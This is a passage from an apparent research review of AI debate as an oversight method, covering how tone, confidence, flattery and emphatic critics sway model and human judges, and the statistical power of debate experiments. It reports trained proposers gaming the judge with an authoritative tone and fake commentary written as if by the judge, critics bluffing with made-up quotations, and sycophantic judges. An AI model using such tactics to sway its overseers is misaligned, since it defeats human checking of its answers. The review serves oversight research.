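| Judge | Excess | Tone on the clearer answer | Tone on the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 | −16 | +5 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | −61 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | −77 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | −55 | −1 |
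| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | −60 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | −68 | −1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | −70 | −2 |

All seven judges far exceeded the margin, as did the eight typed decision models, whose excess was between 24 and 39. The 2026 judges were no less sensitive to tone than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the two oldest judges in the table, which represent 2024. But the newer judges were less affected by the order of the answers. The excess when the two answers swapped places fell from 37 and 21 to 6 or less.

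Presentation also swayed judges whose probabilities were well calibrated. The model D1 had one of the smallest calibration errors among the typed decision models on the open-ended questions, but emotional tone changed 35 in 100 of its verdicts beyond chance.

### When emotion costs a speaker the verdict

In these tests, an emotional tone almost never helped an answer win. Judges chose the clearer answer far less often when it was emotional. Adding emotion to the weaker answer had almost no effect, except that GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it slightly more often.

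If the rewriting also blurred the difference in clarity between the answers, some of the judges' changed verdicts may have been justified. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo fit this explanation, because it became less accurate whichever answer had the tone. The prompt also explained 90% of the variation in which language-model verdicts changed, with some rewrites changing almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. Lukassen and colleagues suggest having people judge the same answers to test whether the rewrites changed more than tone.

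The size of the effect is also uncertain because the estimate depends on which answer had the emotional tone. The changes in the 2026 language models' median accuracy imply that an unemotional answer would beat an equally good emotional one 75% of the time, based on cases where the weaker answer was emotional, or 99% of the time, based on cases where the clearer answer was. Both figures are above the 73% break-even level for Khan's model judges, but the 75% figure depends on a change of only two percentage points in accuracy, near the maximum.

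Even the lower figure would matter in a debate. If judges who are right 76% of the time reacted this strongly, their accuracy would fall to 51% when only the correct side was emotional and rise to 91% when only the wrong side was. The 51% would be three points below Khan's result for consultancy. However, a debater can't choose its opponent's tone, and one that wants to win would avoid a tone that loses verdicts. An emotional tone would therefore mislead judges mainly by accident, for instance if training had made an honest critic harsher than the model it criticises. Assertive wording is different, because the dishonest side can adopt it to its own advantage.

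The judges in these tests also had a different task from most debate judges, because they were told to consider helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. A calm tone may make an answer more helpful. A judge who only has to decide which of two answers is true has less reason to care about tone, so the effect could be smaller.

### A forceful falsehood against a neutral truth

Agarwal and Khanna's experiment is closer to a debate because their judges chose between a true answer and a false one. They took the questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. They kept the correct answers neutral in tone and told the model defending the wrong answer to use emotional language and admit no doubt.

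The researchers' confidence-weighted error combines two measures of how sure the judge is. The first is the judge's rating of its own confidence from 1 to 5, divided by 5. The second is the probability that the judge model assigns to its preferred answer when it has to name one. The researchers multiply the two, so a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, of which seven are right with a confidence of 0.5 and three are wrong with a confidence of 0.9. The ordinary error rate is 30%, but the weighted one is much higher:

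(3 × 0.9) ÷ (3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 44%

The weighted figure is useful when confident mistakes are worse than hesitant ones, for example when a judge passes uncertain cases to a person. It can't be compared with debate's accuracy gain because it also rises with the judge's confidence in its mistakes, which stayed fairly high for Phi-4 14B.

Even the ordinary error rate wouldn't show how much the forceful wording mattered, because the experiment never presents the same wrong answer in neutral wording. One question asks for a historic Spanish football club whose name begins with "Real". The correct answer is Real Union, and the persuasive answer was "It is the legendary club, Real Madrid!!" A judge who chose Real Madrid may have been swayed by the exclamation marks or simply have known the more famous club.

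In the log-odds model, the experiment measures only the difference between how well the judge detects the truth and how strongly the wording misleads it. An accuracy of 60% could come from a judge who ignores tone and is right 60% of the time. It could also come from a judge who would be right 80% of the time if both answers were worded neutrally, but who would pick the more forceful of two otherwise equally convincing answers 73% of the time. The second judge's bias would reach the break-even level for Khan's model judges. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed the judge to compare the same two answers in neutral wording.

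Most of the judges made more confidence-weighted errors on ordinary questions than on questions designed to mislead. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that judges may be less suspicious of a persuasive style when the question looks harmless, but the two kinds of question also differ in content, which might explain the result instead.

### Separating what lawyers argue from how they argue it

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tried to find out how much of a model's persuasiveness comes from the substance of its legal arguments and how much from their form. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so that competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about the result. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote arguments for both sides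 of each case. They then tested 20 configurations of model judges, many of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

Each model argued randomly chosen sides against the other models. If the judges had decided only on the merits of the cases, every model would have won about half the time. The stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of cases on average, depending on the judge. When the most persuasive advocate faced the least persuasive one, it won between 63% and 91%.

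Break-even win rates over assigned consultancy run from 59% to 73%, and the averages cover much of that range. But the averages can't measure how much a persuasive style would lower accuracy, because the cases have no agreed correct answer and the stronger advocates may have made better legal points.

To separate the effects of substance and presentation, the researchers gave the advocates a summary of the arguments the lawyers had made in the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed important points, the summary should have helped them catch up. The gaps between advocates shrank for 14 of the 20 judge set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount.

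GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 also each debated a copy of itself, with only one side given the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, although only one result was significant by itself. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, won 56% to 68% of cases with the summary, and GPT-5.1 won 51% to 59%. Substance therefore made some difference, mostly for GPT-4o, which had more to gain from being told what to argue.

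Across the four judges, the summary improved GPT-4o's log-odds of winning by 0.23 to 0.76, while the gap between the strongest and weakest advocates was 0.97 to 2.16. For each judge, the summary's effect was an estimated 23% to 37% of this gap. The rest of the gap isn't all due to form, since a stronger advocate may also choose better among the available points, apply them more carefully to the facts or add new ones. The estimate is also imprecise because most of the individual results could be due to chance.

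Differences between countries also suggest that substance matters. The researchers expected models to have learned more about American law than Irish law, and so to be better at recognising a strong legal argument in American cases. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the choice of advocate affected verdicts more in the American cases than in the Irish ones. But the variation between countries was statistically significant in only 13 of the 40, and there were only five cases from each country.

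Human readers only partly shared the model judges' preferences. Two law graduates each compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, little more than they would have by guessing. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last, so the models may be responding to features that these readers didn't consider important.

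#### Hearing one side or both

The same study tested how judges react to hearing only one side, as they would in consultancy. Each judge first decided a case from the facts, then received an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite conclusion. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed their decisions in 7% to 19% of cases. Qwen3-32B changed its decision in 81% of cases, or 93% with its reasoning mode on.

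When the prompt also included the judge's own earlier decision, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way much more often, in 55% to 66% of cases. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which has less influence when two advocates disagree and the user takes no side. With judges like these, persuasive presentation could therefore do more damage in consultancy than in debate.

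A judge can also seem resistant to persuasion in a two-sided test because it can't tell the arguments apart. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the judge least affected by which advocate argued which side. But it reversed its decision in 58% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the parties, and in 82% of cases after hearing only the opposing argument. Its low sensitivity to skilled advocates probably came from guessing. Likewise, in tests of confidence and tone, a judge that guesses will show little preference for assertive wording and gain little from debate.

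## What an opponent and training do to presentation effects

When one debater relies on length, confidence or tone, the opponent can copy the style or point out that an impressive claim is unsupported, and either response could cancel the presentation effect. But developers would use debate mainly to train models, and training rewards whatever wins, including a style that the judge favours for no good reason.

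### When both sides can use the same style

Under the log-odds model, a feature that both sides share leaves the verdict unchanged only if both gain equally from it. If the feature adds *b*₁ to the log-odds of the correct side and *b*₂ to those of the wrong side,

accuracy = s(*a* + *b*₁ − *b*₂)

Khan's human judges were right in 88% of debates. If more polished wording added 0.5 log-odds for the correct side and 1.0 for the wrong one, their accuracy would fall to about 82%, and debate would lose more than half of its ten-point lead over consultancy. If the values were reversed, accuracy would rise to 92%. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on which side gains more from better presentation.

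Khan and colleagues came close to testing this when they made debaters more persuasive without using the correct answers. A debater wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument, and GPT-4 Turbo, which could not see the story, picked the draft it rated most persuasive. The researchers used this method and revision after criticism to build twenty debaters from four models, and ranked them in a tournament. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. The higher a debater's rating, the more accurate the judge was, because the stronger debaters had improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. The pattern also held for judge models that had not been used to select drafts.

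By contrast, selecting consultants in the same way made judges less accurate. Consultants who defended wrong answers gained more than those who defended correct ones. The researchers suggest that these models initially argued badly for wrong answers because their developers had trained them to be honest, which left them more room to improve when defending wrong answers. The debaters were the same models and had the same room to improve, so the presence of an opponent probably explains the different result.

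Debate and consultancy also seem to produce different kinds of error. When GPT-4 Turbo judged each debate several times and the majority decided, accuracy rose by 4 points. The same procedure lowered accuracy in consultancy by up to half a point. A majority vote removes errors that vary between readings, but not those that a persuasive case causes every time.

However, better evidence may explain why judges became more accurate in debate. Within each model family, stronger debaters quoted genuine passages more often and at greater length, while weaker debaters more often repeated or invented quotations.

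Khan's test of quotations with and without arguments supports this explanation, since judges were most accurate with quotations alone. Copies of one model wrote the prose for both sides under the same limits, but prose as a whole still helped the wrong side more (*b*₂ was larger than *b*₁), so equal access to it didn't cancel its effect.

Prose contains claims as well as presentation, though. In the freighter example, the log entry about the batteries supports answer A almost by itself. The engineer's line that nobody must know where they are supports answer B only if someone connects it to the accident, and that connection is a false claim as well as wording. The wrong side may need prose more, because fewer passages support its answer.

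Khan's model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and weak judges such as GPT-3.5 Turbo became much less accurate after that. This suggests that replies don't reliably expose empty claims, since longer debates should help if they did. In consultancy, by contrast, wrong consultants became less convincing as the judge had more rounds to question them.

#### Better arguments for the side a model doesn't believe

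A debater's own beliefs can also affect how it presents a case. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), using 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, which have no official answers. They first asked four models each question several times and in different words, to find out which side each model consistently took. All four, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, were more persuasive when arguing for their own side.

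GPT-5 then compared single arguments that the same model had written for and against that model's position, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's position as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence, examples and attacks on the opponent. The researchers note that lying takes people more effort and often leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt that this explanation applies to models.

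On a factual question, the side that a capable model doesn't believe is usually the wrong one. If models also presented that side better on factual questions, the wrong side would usually have the better-presented case, even with copies of one model arguing both sides. The better-presented arguments lost more often in this study, but that doesn't show that the opponent exposed anything wrong with them. On average, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave 84.5% of its verdicts on a question to the same side, whichever models were debating. If it shared most of the debaters' opinions, they would have won more often when defending their own side, however well they argued.

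### When the truth is easier to defend

Debate depends on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A related but weaker claim is that it is easier to persuade people of something true than of something false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this weaker claim in four experiments. Participants answered thirty two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half right. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, who argued for an assigned answer for up to five minutes, and answered again. The adviser had no opponent, so the set-up resembles consultancy.

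In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer. Half the participants were right at first and half were wrong, so the consultancy formula gives their accuracy afterwards by averaging how often they accepted a true answer and how often they resisted a false one.

| Adviser | Participants' average confidence at the start | Persuaded of a true answer | Persuaded of a false answer | Accuracy afterwards |
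|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (first experiment) | 21% | 76% | 82% | 47% |
| GPT-5 (fourth experiment) | 90% | 78% | 63% | 58% |
| Other participants (fourth experiment) | 90% | 65% | 33% | 66% |

When people were unsure, true answers had no advantage, and the small difference in favour of false answers could be chance. When people were confident, human advisers did much better with true answers. GPT-5 also did better with true answers, but the 15-point gap was not quite statistically significant. GPT-5 was more persuasive than the human advisers, yet the people it advised ended up less accurate.

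Judges who can't read the story behind a question usually start without a firm opinion, like the participants in the first experiment. A true answer may have little advantage with these judges until an opponent or a checked quotation gives them a reason to doubt the false one.

Explaining an answer in conversation seems to help true answers more than false ones. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint that stated the answer. When the hint contradicted their first answer, they accepted 25% of true hints and 32% of false ones. In conversations where participants weren't told afterwards whether they had been right, the adviser succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. This comparison was exploratory, and the gap between true and false answers was too small to detect in participants' first conversations.

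Some of the truth's advantage came from models conceding when they had to defend false answers. Across the experiments, model advisers conceded in 8% of conversations when defending a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 when defending a true one. When they conceded to someone who disagreed with them, they succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 71% otherwise. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. Khan's debaters had also often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. Training a model to win should stop it from conceding, which would remove this part of the truth's advantage.

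#### Flattery

Jones and colleagues also tagged each conversation for fourteen features, mostly persuasion strategies. Flattery had the clearest association with success. With the other strategies held constant, the odds that the adviser succeeded were 1.8 times as high when it flattered the participant. If flattery caused that difference, it would correspond to a matched-quality win rate of about 65%, the break-even level for Michael's human judges, though in a debate both sides can flatter the judge. Advisers may, however, have flattered people who were already starting to agree. Flattery in the adviser's first message was also associated with success, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had begun the conversation. Only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could show whether it caused the success.

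### What a critic learns when it trains to win

The experiments so far used models that had not been trained for the task. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to play two roles in debates about competition-style mathematics problems. As proposer, it wrote a solution, and as critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. It read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

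The researchers compared this with training the proposer alone against the same judge, and with training it on the true answers. On problems held back from training, the proposer's highest accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain of about two points comes from comparing four debate runs with three runs without a critic. The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

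The results after accuracy peaked matter more. Without a critic, the judge gave ever higher rewards while the solutions became less accurate, but with one, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training. Developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so they would benefit from a method that doesn't become less accurate as training continues.

Presentation played a large part in the decline. Without a critic, the proposer learned to use an authoritative tone and to add commentary written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such commentary by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer still relied on mathematical shortcuts but did not develop the authoritative tone or add the fake commentary.

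Showing the judge an alternative was not enough to achieve this. In a preliminary test, the judge chose between two solutions to the same problem without a critic. The proposer learned to exploit this judge faster than it learned to exploit a judge that read a single solution, because the comparing judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

#### The critic's style

The critic also developed presentation tricks. Kenton and colleagues report that in early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and longer and won almost every time, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. To prevent this, the researchers penalised critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Training was similar under all three limits.

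Despite the limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters, called flaws fatal and insisted that the judge reject the solution. At 150 words it was more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often did. By the end they rarely conceded and behaved just like critics told to argue against every solution.

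The researchers accept some dishonesty from the critic. They keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so the dishonesty does no harm as long as the solutions improve. They are more concerned about the word limits, which may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

The emphatic style did more damage when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, including made-up quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. When the researchers let the proposer reply, its replies were also emphatic and accusatory, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. This is the best evidence from training that a reply can counteract the effects of presentation.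 Adding a reply had no benefit with the stronger judge, whose verdicts the critic had not corrupted.

Persuading the judge of the truth was hard. In a further test, the researchers trained only the critic and used the true answers to reward it. It learned fairly well to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or changed its verdict too rarely.

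### How training moves a feature to the wrong side

Before training, a feature such as bold type might appear in only some arguments, with little connection to which side is right. In that case, the errors it causes largely cancel, as the random-placement formula shows. During training, arguments with the feature win slightly more often and earn more reward, so the model uses the feature more. Eventually it appears in nearly every argument the model writes in that role.

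A style of presentation can spread faster than a skill because a judge who is impressed by emphasis may be impressed whatever the subject, while a method for solving one kind of equation helps only with similar problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, what the proposer learned about persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than what it learned about mathematics from the true answers.

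Which side has the feature depends on the debaters' roles. If two copies of a model each defend an assigned answer, both learn the style, and its effects cancel as long as both use it equally well. If a critic always argues against the solution, its style supports the wrong side whenever the solution is correct, so *q*, the share of debates in which the feature misleads, equals the proposer's accuracy. With a proposer accuracy of 74.7%, the critic's emphasis would mislead in about three out of four debates.

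An emphatic critic misleads the judge more often as the proposer improves, because more of the solutions it argues against are correct. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the critic writes neutrally, and an emphatic argument wins 70% of comparisons with an equally good neutral one. If half of the solutions are correct, an emphatic critic lowers the judge's accuracy to 77%. If three quarters are correct, accuracy falls to 70%.

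The order of speaking can add to the critic's advantage. In some debates in the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying in the same round, and won far more than half of these debates in all but one pairing of models. A critic who answers a finished solution has the same advantage, unless the proposer is allowed to reply.

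A debater could also learn to use a style only when it needs one, such as when defending an answer it believes is wrong. Models already vary their style this way to some extent. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, models arguing for false answers were more likely to begin by acknowledging the other person's view and less likely to use mathematics. Carro's debaters were more aggressive when they argued against their own beliefs. Even before training, then, features like these may depend on which answer a model is defending.

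Replacing the single judge with a panel might make exploitation harder, since a style that sways one judge may not sway another. Carro and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of panel. Human panels that used weighted voting improved from 45.8% accuracy before the debate to 65.3% after it, while no type of panel significantly improved the accuracy of model judges. The debaters weren't trained against these judges, so the study doesn't show whether a panel would resist a debater who had learned its preferences.

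### When the judge gets worse and the model gets better

The earlier sections report how much debate improves the judge's accuracy. Training aims instead to make the proposer's answers more accurate. This can work even when presentation makes the judge's verdicts unreliable, as long as the judge gives correct solutions more reward on average than wrong ones.

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and three quarters of all solutions are correct. The judge is then right about 75% of them. Now suppose the critic adopts a style that lowers the log-odds of acceptance by 2 for every solution:

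| | Neutral critic | Emphatic critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 80% | 35% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 40% | 8% |
| Judge accuracy | 75% | 49% |

The judge now does no better than chance, but a correct solution still receives about four times as much reward as a wrong one, so training would continue to push the proposer towards correct solutions.

This has a limit. If the style lowered the log-odds by 5, the judge would accept only 2.6% of correct solutions and 0.4% of wrong ones. With eight votes per solution, about four out of five correct solutions would get no votes to accept, like nearly all the wrong ones, so the proposer would have little to learn from. Something similar may have happened when Kenton's critic had no word limit and won almost every debate.

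A milder version occurred in a similar experiment from about the same time, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language, whether or not they contained a mistake, and a weak judge rejected more and more correct ones. The proposer's accuracy still rose, and ended higher than when it trained without a critic. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why the other researchers restricted its private reasoning, so part of the rise may come from learning to work within that restriction.

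A judge this unreliable would be useless for checking answers after training, so the same debate protocol could improve a model while misleading its developers about which answers to trust.

#### Selecting answers instead of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on AI oversight, tested the effect of a critic without training any models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote fifty solutions to each problem and fifty critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each pair of solution and critique with a single word, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to accepting the solution. They simulated a proposer that picks, from several solutions, the one the judge is most likely to accept. The more solutions the proposer can pick from, the more strongly it optimises against the judge.

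The 28 problems covered programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. Optimising without a critic made the judge accept more programming solutions, though fewer were correct. The same procedure improved accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced over-fitting to the judge on programming problems and proofs. Letting the proposer reply improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

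Debate also gives the models more text in which to work on the problem, which might explain the improvement. To check this, the researchers gave a proposer without a critic as much extra room to reason as the longest critique and reply combined. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra reasoning helped more on proofs.

Choosing the most persuasive critique instead of an ordinary one made no detectable difference overall, but it did on some individual programming problems. On five of the ten problems, the more persuasive critiques were better at identifying a specific input on which the program failed, and selecting them improved accuracy. On another, no critique identified such an input, and selecting the most persuasive ones reduced accuracy. Pressure to persuade seems to favour substantive critiques when the critic can find an error that the judge can check, and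 less useful critiques when it can't.

The researchers acknowledge that this method selects solutions and critiques for one problem at a time, so it can't find a style that works on all problems. Training can produce such a style, as the emphatic critics show, so a trained critic would probably exploit presentation more than these results suggest.

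## Whether the experiments were large enough to tell

Several experiments found that debate made human judges about ten percentage points more accurate than consultancy did. Each result comes from a limited number of judgments, so part of the difference may be due to chance. The effects of presentation are even harder to distinguish from chance, because a style that removed half of debate's advantage would lower accuracy by only about five points.

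### How many judgments a comparison needs

Researchers usually say a study has detected a difference when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two protocols were equally accurate. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and the usual target is 80%.

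If judges' true accuracies under two protocols are *p*₁ and *p*₂, a study with 80% power needs this many independent judgments under each protocol:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The square brackets contain the variation in verdicts from one judgment to the next. A difference is significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. Adding 0.842 to the 1.96 means that 80% of studies will reach significance.

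Michael and colleagues found accuracies of 84% and 74%. If those were the true values, the formula would give

7.85 × (0.1344 + 0.1924) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 257

judgments per protocol. Detecting 84% against 79% takes about 943, because the formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. Debate's two-point gain over double consultancy in the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues (77% against 75%) would take about 7,200.

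For a study that already exists, the same reasoning gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that it had an 80% chance of detecting:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂]

The square root is the standard error, and 1.96 times the standard error on either side of the observed difference gives its 95% interval.

### Experiments with human judges

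The intervals in this table were calculated for this report from the published accuracies, treating all judgments as independent. Michael and colleagues report how many debates and consultancies they ran. Khan and colleagues report only a total of 953 test judgments, but their error rates are consistent with a roughly even split between debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues' percentages are consistent with 92 judges in debate and 80 in consultancy.

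| Study | Judgments (debate, consultancy) | Debate gain | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect | Range for the break-even win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 154, 96 | 10 | 0 to 21 | 15 | 50% to 78% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 87, 76 | −2 | −15 to 11 | 18 | |
| Khan and colleagues | About 476 each | 10 | 5 to 15 | 7 | 59% to 75% |
| Carro and colleagues | 92, 80 | 9 | −6 to 24 | 21 | Up to 72% |

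The last column shows the resulting uncertainty in the break-even effect. For Khan's human judges, the estimate is 67%, but it could be as low as 59% or as high as 75%. For Michael's judges, the lower end is 50%, so the data barely rule out a debate gain of zero, which would leave nothing for a presentation effect to cancel.

If debate's true gain was 10 points, Michael and colleagues had a little less than an even chance of detecting it with human debaters. Their p-value was 0.04. The published figures fit 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates, and one fewer would have raised the p-value to 0.06. They did not correct for multiple tests, as one of them later acknowledged. Correcting for two comparisons, one with human debaters and one with GPT-4, would lower the threshold to 0.025, and the result would no longer be significant. In their defence, the comparison with human debaters was their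 primary one, and more data would have taken a long time to collect. A human debate took about two person-hours, so 257 sessions under each protocol would take about 1,000 person-hours.

Khan and colleagues have the strongest evidence. They tested debate against consultancy twice, once with finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and once with judges who could question the speakers (p = 0.048). Both results survive the Holm correction, which compares the smaller p-value with 0.025 and, if it passes, the larger one with 0.05. They had also run seven preliminary experiments while adjusting the set-up, and debate came out ahead in all six that appear to have included both protocols. The judges were largely the same people, so these aren't fully independent replications, but debate is unlikely to have come out ahead so often by luck.

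Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 20 people in each of ten cells (five protocols, each with judges who began with true or false general beliefs) to have 80% power to detect a medium effect. By convention, a medium effect means that group averages vary a quarter as much as results within groups. For two groups that are right about half the time, that is a gap of 25 percentage points. The study had 507 participants, more than twice the minimum, but it could still easily miss a 10-point gain between two protocols.

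#### Repeated questions and judges

The 953 judgments in Khan's test came from 21 people answering the same 47 questions. Verdicts on the same question tend to agree, because some questions are easy and some debaters happen to find a decisive quotation. Ten verdicts on one question therefore carry less information than ten verdicts on ten questions. If the average question has *m* verdicts and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the effective sample size is

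effective sample = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

With no correlation, every verdict counts in full. With perfect correlation, each question counts once, however many people answer it.

This problem is smaller when the same questions and judges appear under both protocols. A hard question lowers accuracy in both debate and consultancy, so its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. But debate may still help more on some questions than on others. If that leaves a correlation of 0.1 between judgments on the same question, the roughly 476 debate judgments in Khan's test carry about as much information as 250 independent ones, and the interval for the gain widens from 5–15 points to about 3.5–16.5 points. The gain still looks real, because the wider interval excludes zero.

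Khan and colleagues found that accuracy varied much more from judge to judge when a consultant defended the wrong answer than when judges read debates. A different group of 21 judges might therefore have had noticeably different accuracy with consultancy.

Michael and colleagues checked for both problems. They sometimes ran several debates about the same question, but verdicts on one question varied about as much as verdicts overall, so the repetition probably mattered little. Judges differed more, and the two best were right in all 36 human debates they judged. A statistical model that allowed for such differences gave a p-value of 0.0487 for debate's advantage, but it couldn't correct for timing. The researchers added consultancy several months after debates had begun, and the mix of participants had changed by then.

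#### A significant result beside a non-significant one

In Carro's study, judges became significantly more accurate after debate (p = 0.028) but not after consultancy (p = 1.0). Neither test compares debate with consultancy, so these results don't show that debate works better. In a direct comparison, final accuracy was 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with an interval from −6 to 24.

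The gap between the groups is larger, about 19 points, when measured by how much each group changed, but more than half of it comes from the debate group starting lower. Groups this small can easily start ten points apart by chance.

Michael and colleagues found a significant gain with human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters. Concluding from these results that the two gains differ would be the same mistake, because the interval for the 12-point difference runs from about −4 to 28, which includes zero. Michael and colleagues suggest that debate becomes more useful as debaters improve, but better evidence for this is the later finding by Khan and colleagues that more persuasive model debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

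A non-significant difference is not evidence that two results are equal. Carro and colleagues found nearly equal accuracy on debated and related claims, which they take to suggest that the benefit carries over. However, their interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to 13.3 points, so the benefit could also be much smaller for related claims.

#### Why small studies overstate effects

In a study the size of Michael's, the standard error of debate's gain over consultancy is about 5.4 points, so a gain has to reach about 10.5 points to be significant. If the true gain is 5 points, only 15% of such studies would find a significant result. Those studies would report an average gain of 13 points, so anyone who read only them would think the gain was more than twice its true size.

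Michael's result is almost exactly at this threshold, which is a reason to suspect that it is exaggerated. But Khan's study had about half the standard error and also found a gain of 10 points. The debate literature also includes the two null results from 2022, so it doesn't consist only of successes.

If the three studies measured the same true gain, weighting each by its precision gives a combined estimate of 10 points, with an interval from 6 to 14. The interval widens to about 5 to 15 if verdicts on the same question in Khan's study have a correlation of 0.1. The three results of 10, 10 and 9 points are closer together than results from studies of this size usually are, which makes the gain look more precisely known than it is.

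### Experiments with model judges

Model judges can assess the same solution under several protocols, because nothing carries over from one assessment to the next. Elasky and colleagues used this to compare debate and open consultancy problem by problem, so that differences in difficulty between problems cancel out. They estimated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the problems.

| Debater and judge | Problems in the set | Debate gain in macro-F1 | 95% interval |
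|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 120 | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 976 | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 976 | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

Elasky and colleagues also calculated minimum detectable effects of about 3.3 and 4.6 points for the last two pairings, so they conclude only that debate did not add more than about 3 to 5 points there. That is a much more informative null result than the one for GPT-4 debaters in Michael's study, where the interval still allowed a gain of 11 points.

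Here the evidence does support a difference between the significant and non-significant gains. The gains for the larger Qwen pairing and the gpt-oss pairing differ by 12.6 points, with an interval of roughly 8 to 17. The three large gains also remain significant after correction for the five main comparisons.

Elasky and colleagues explain the contrast by the critic's advantage over the judge and the judge's own checking. This explanation is less certain than the contrast itself, because a claim about which pairs of models benefit rests on only five pairs. Nearly a thousand problems give a precise figure for one pair, but adding more problems wouldn't add more pairs.

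### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these comparisons shows whether presentation can remove debate's advantage. Liu and colleagues varied style only in debates. A full test would use a two-by-two design, in which judges see debate and the protocol it is compared with, each with and without a persuasive style on the wrong side.

Suppose the true accuracies are these:

| | Neutral wording | Persuasive style on the wrong side | Loss |
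|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 77% | 7 points |
| Consultancy | 74% | 72% | 2 points |
| Debate gain | 10 points | 5 points | 5 points |

Style has halved debate's advantage. To detect this, a study has to show that the loss in debate is larger than the loss in consultancy, a difference of 5 points. Each of the four accuracies adds its own sampling error:

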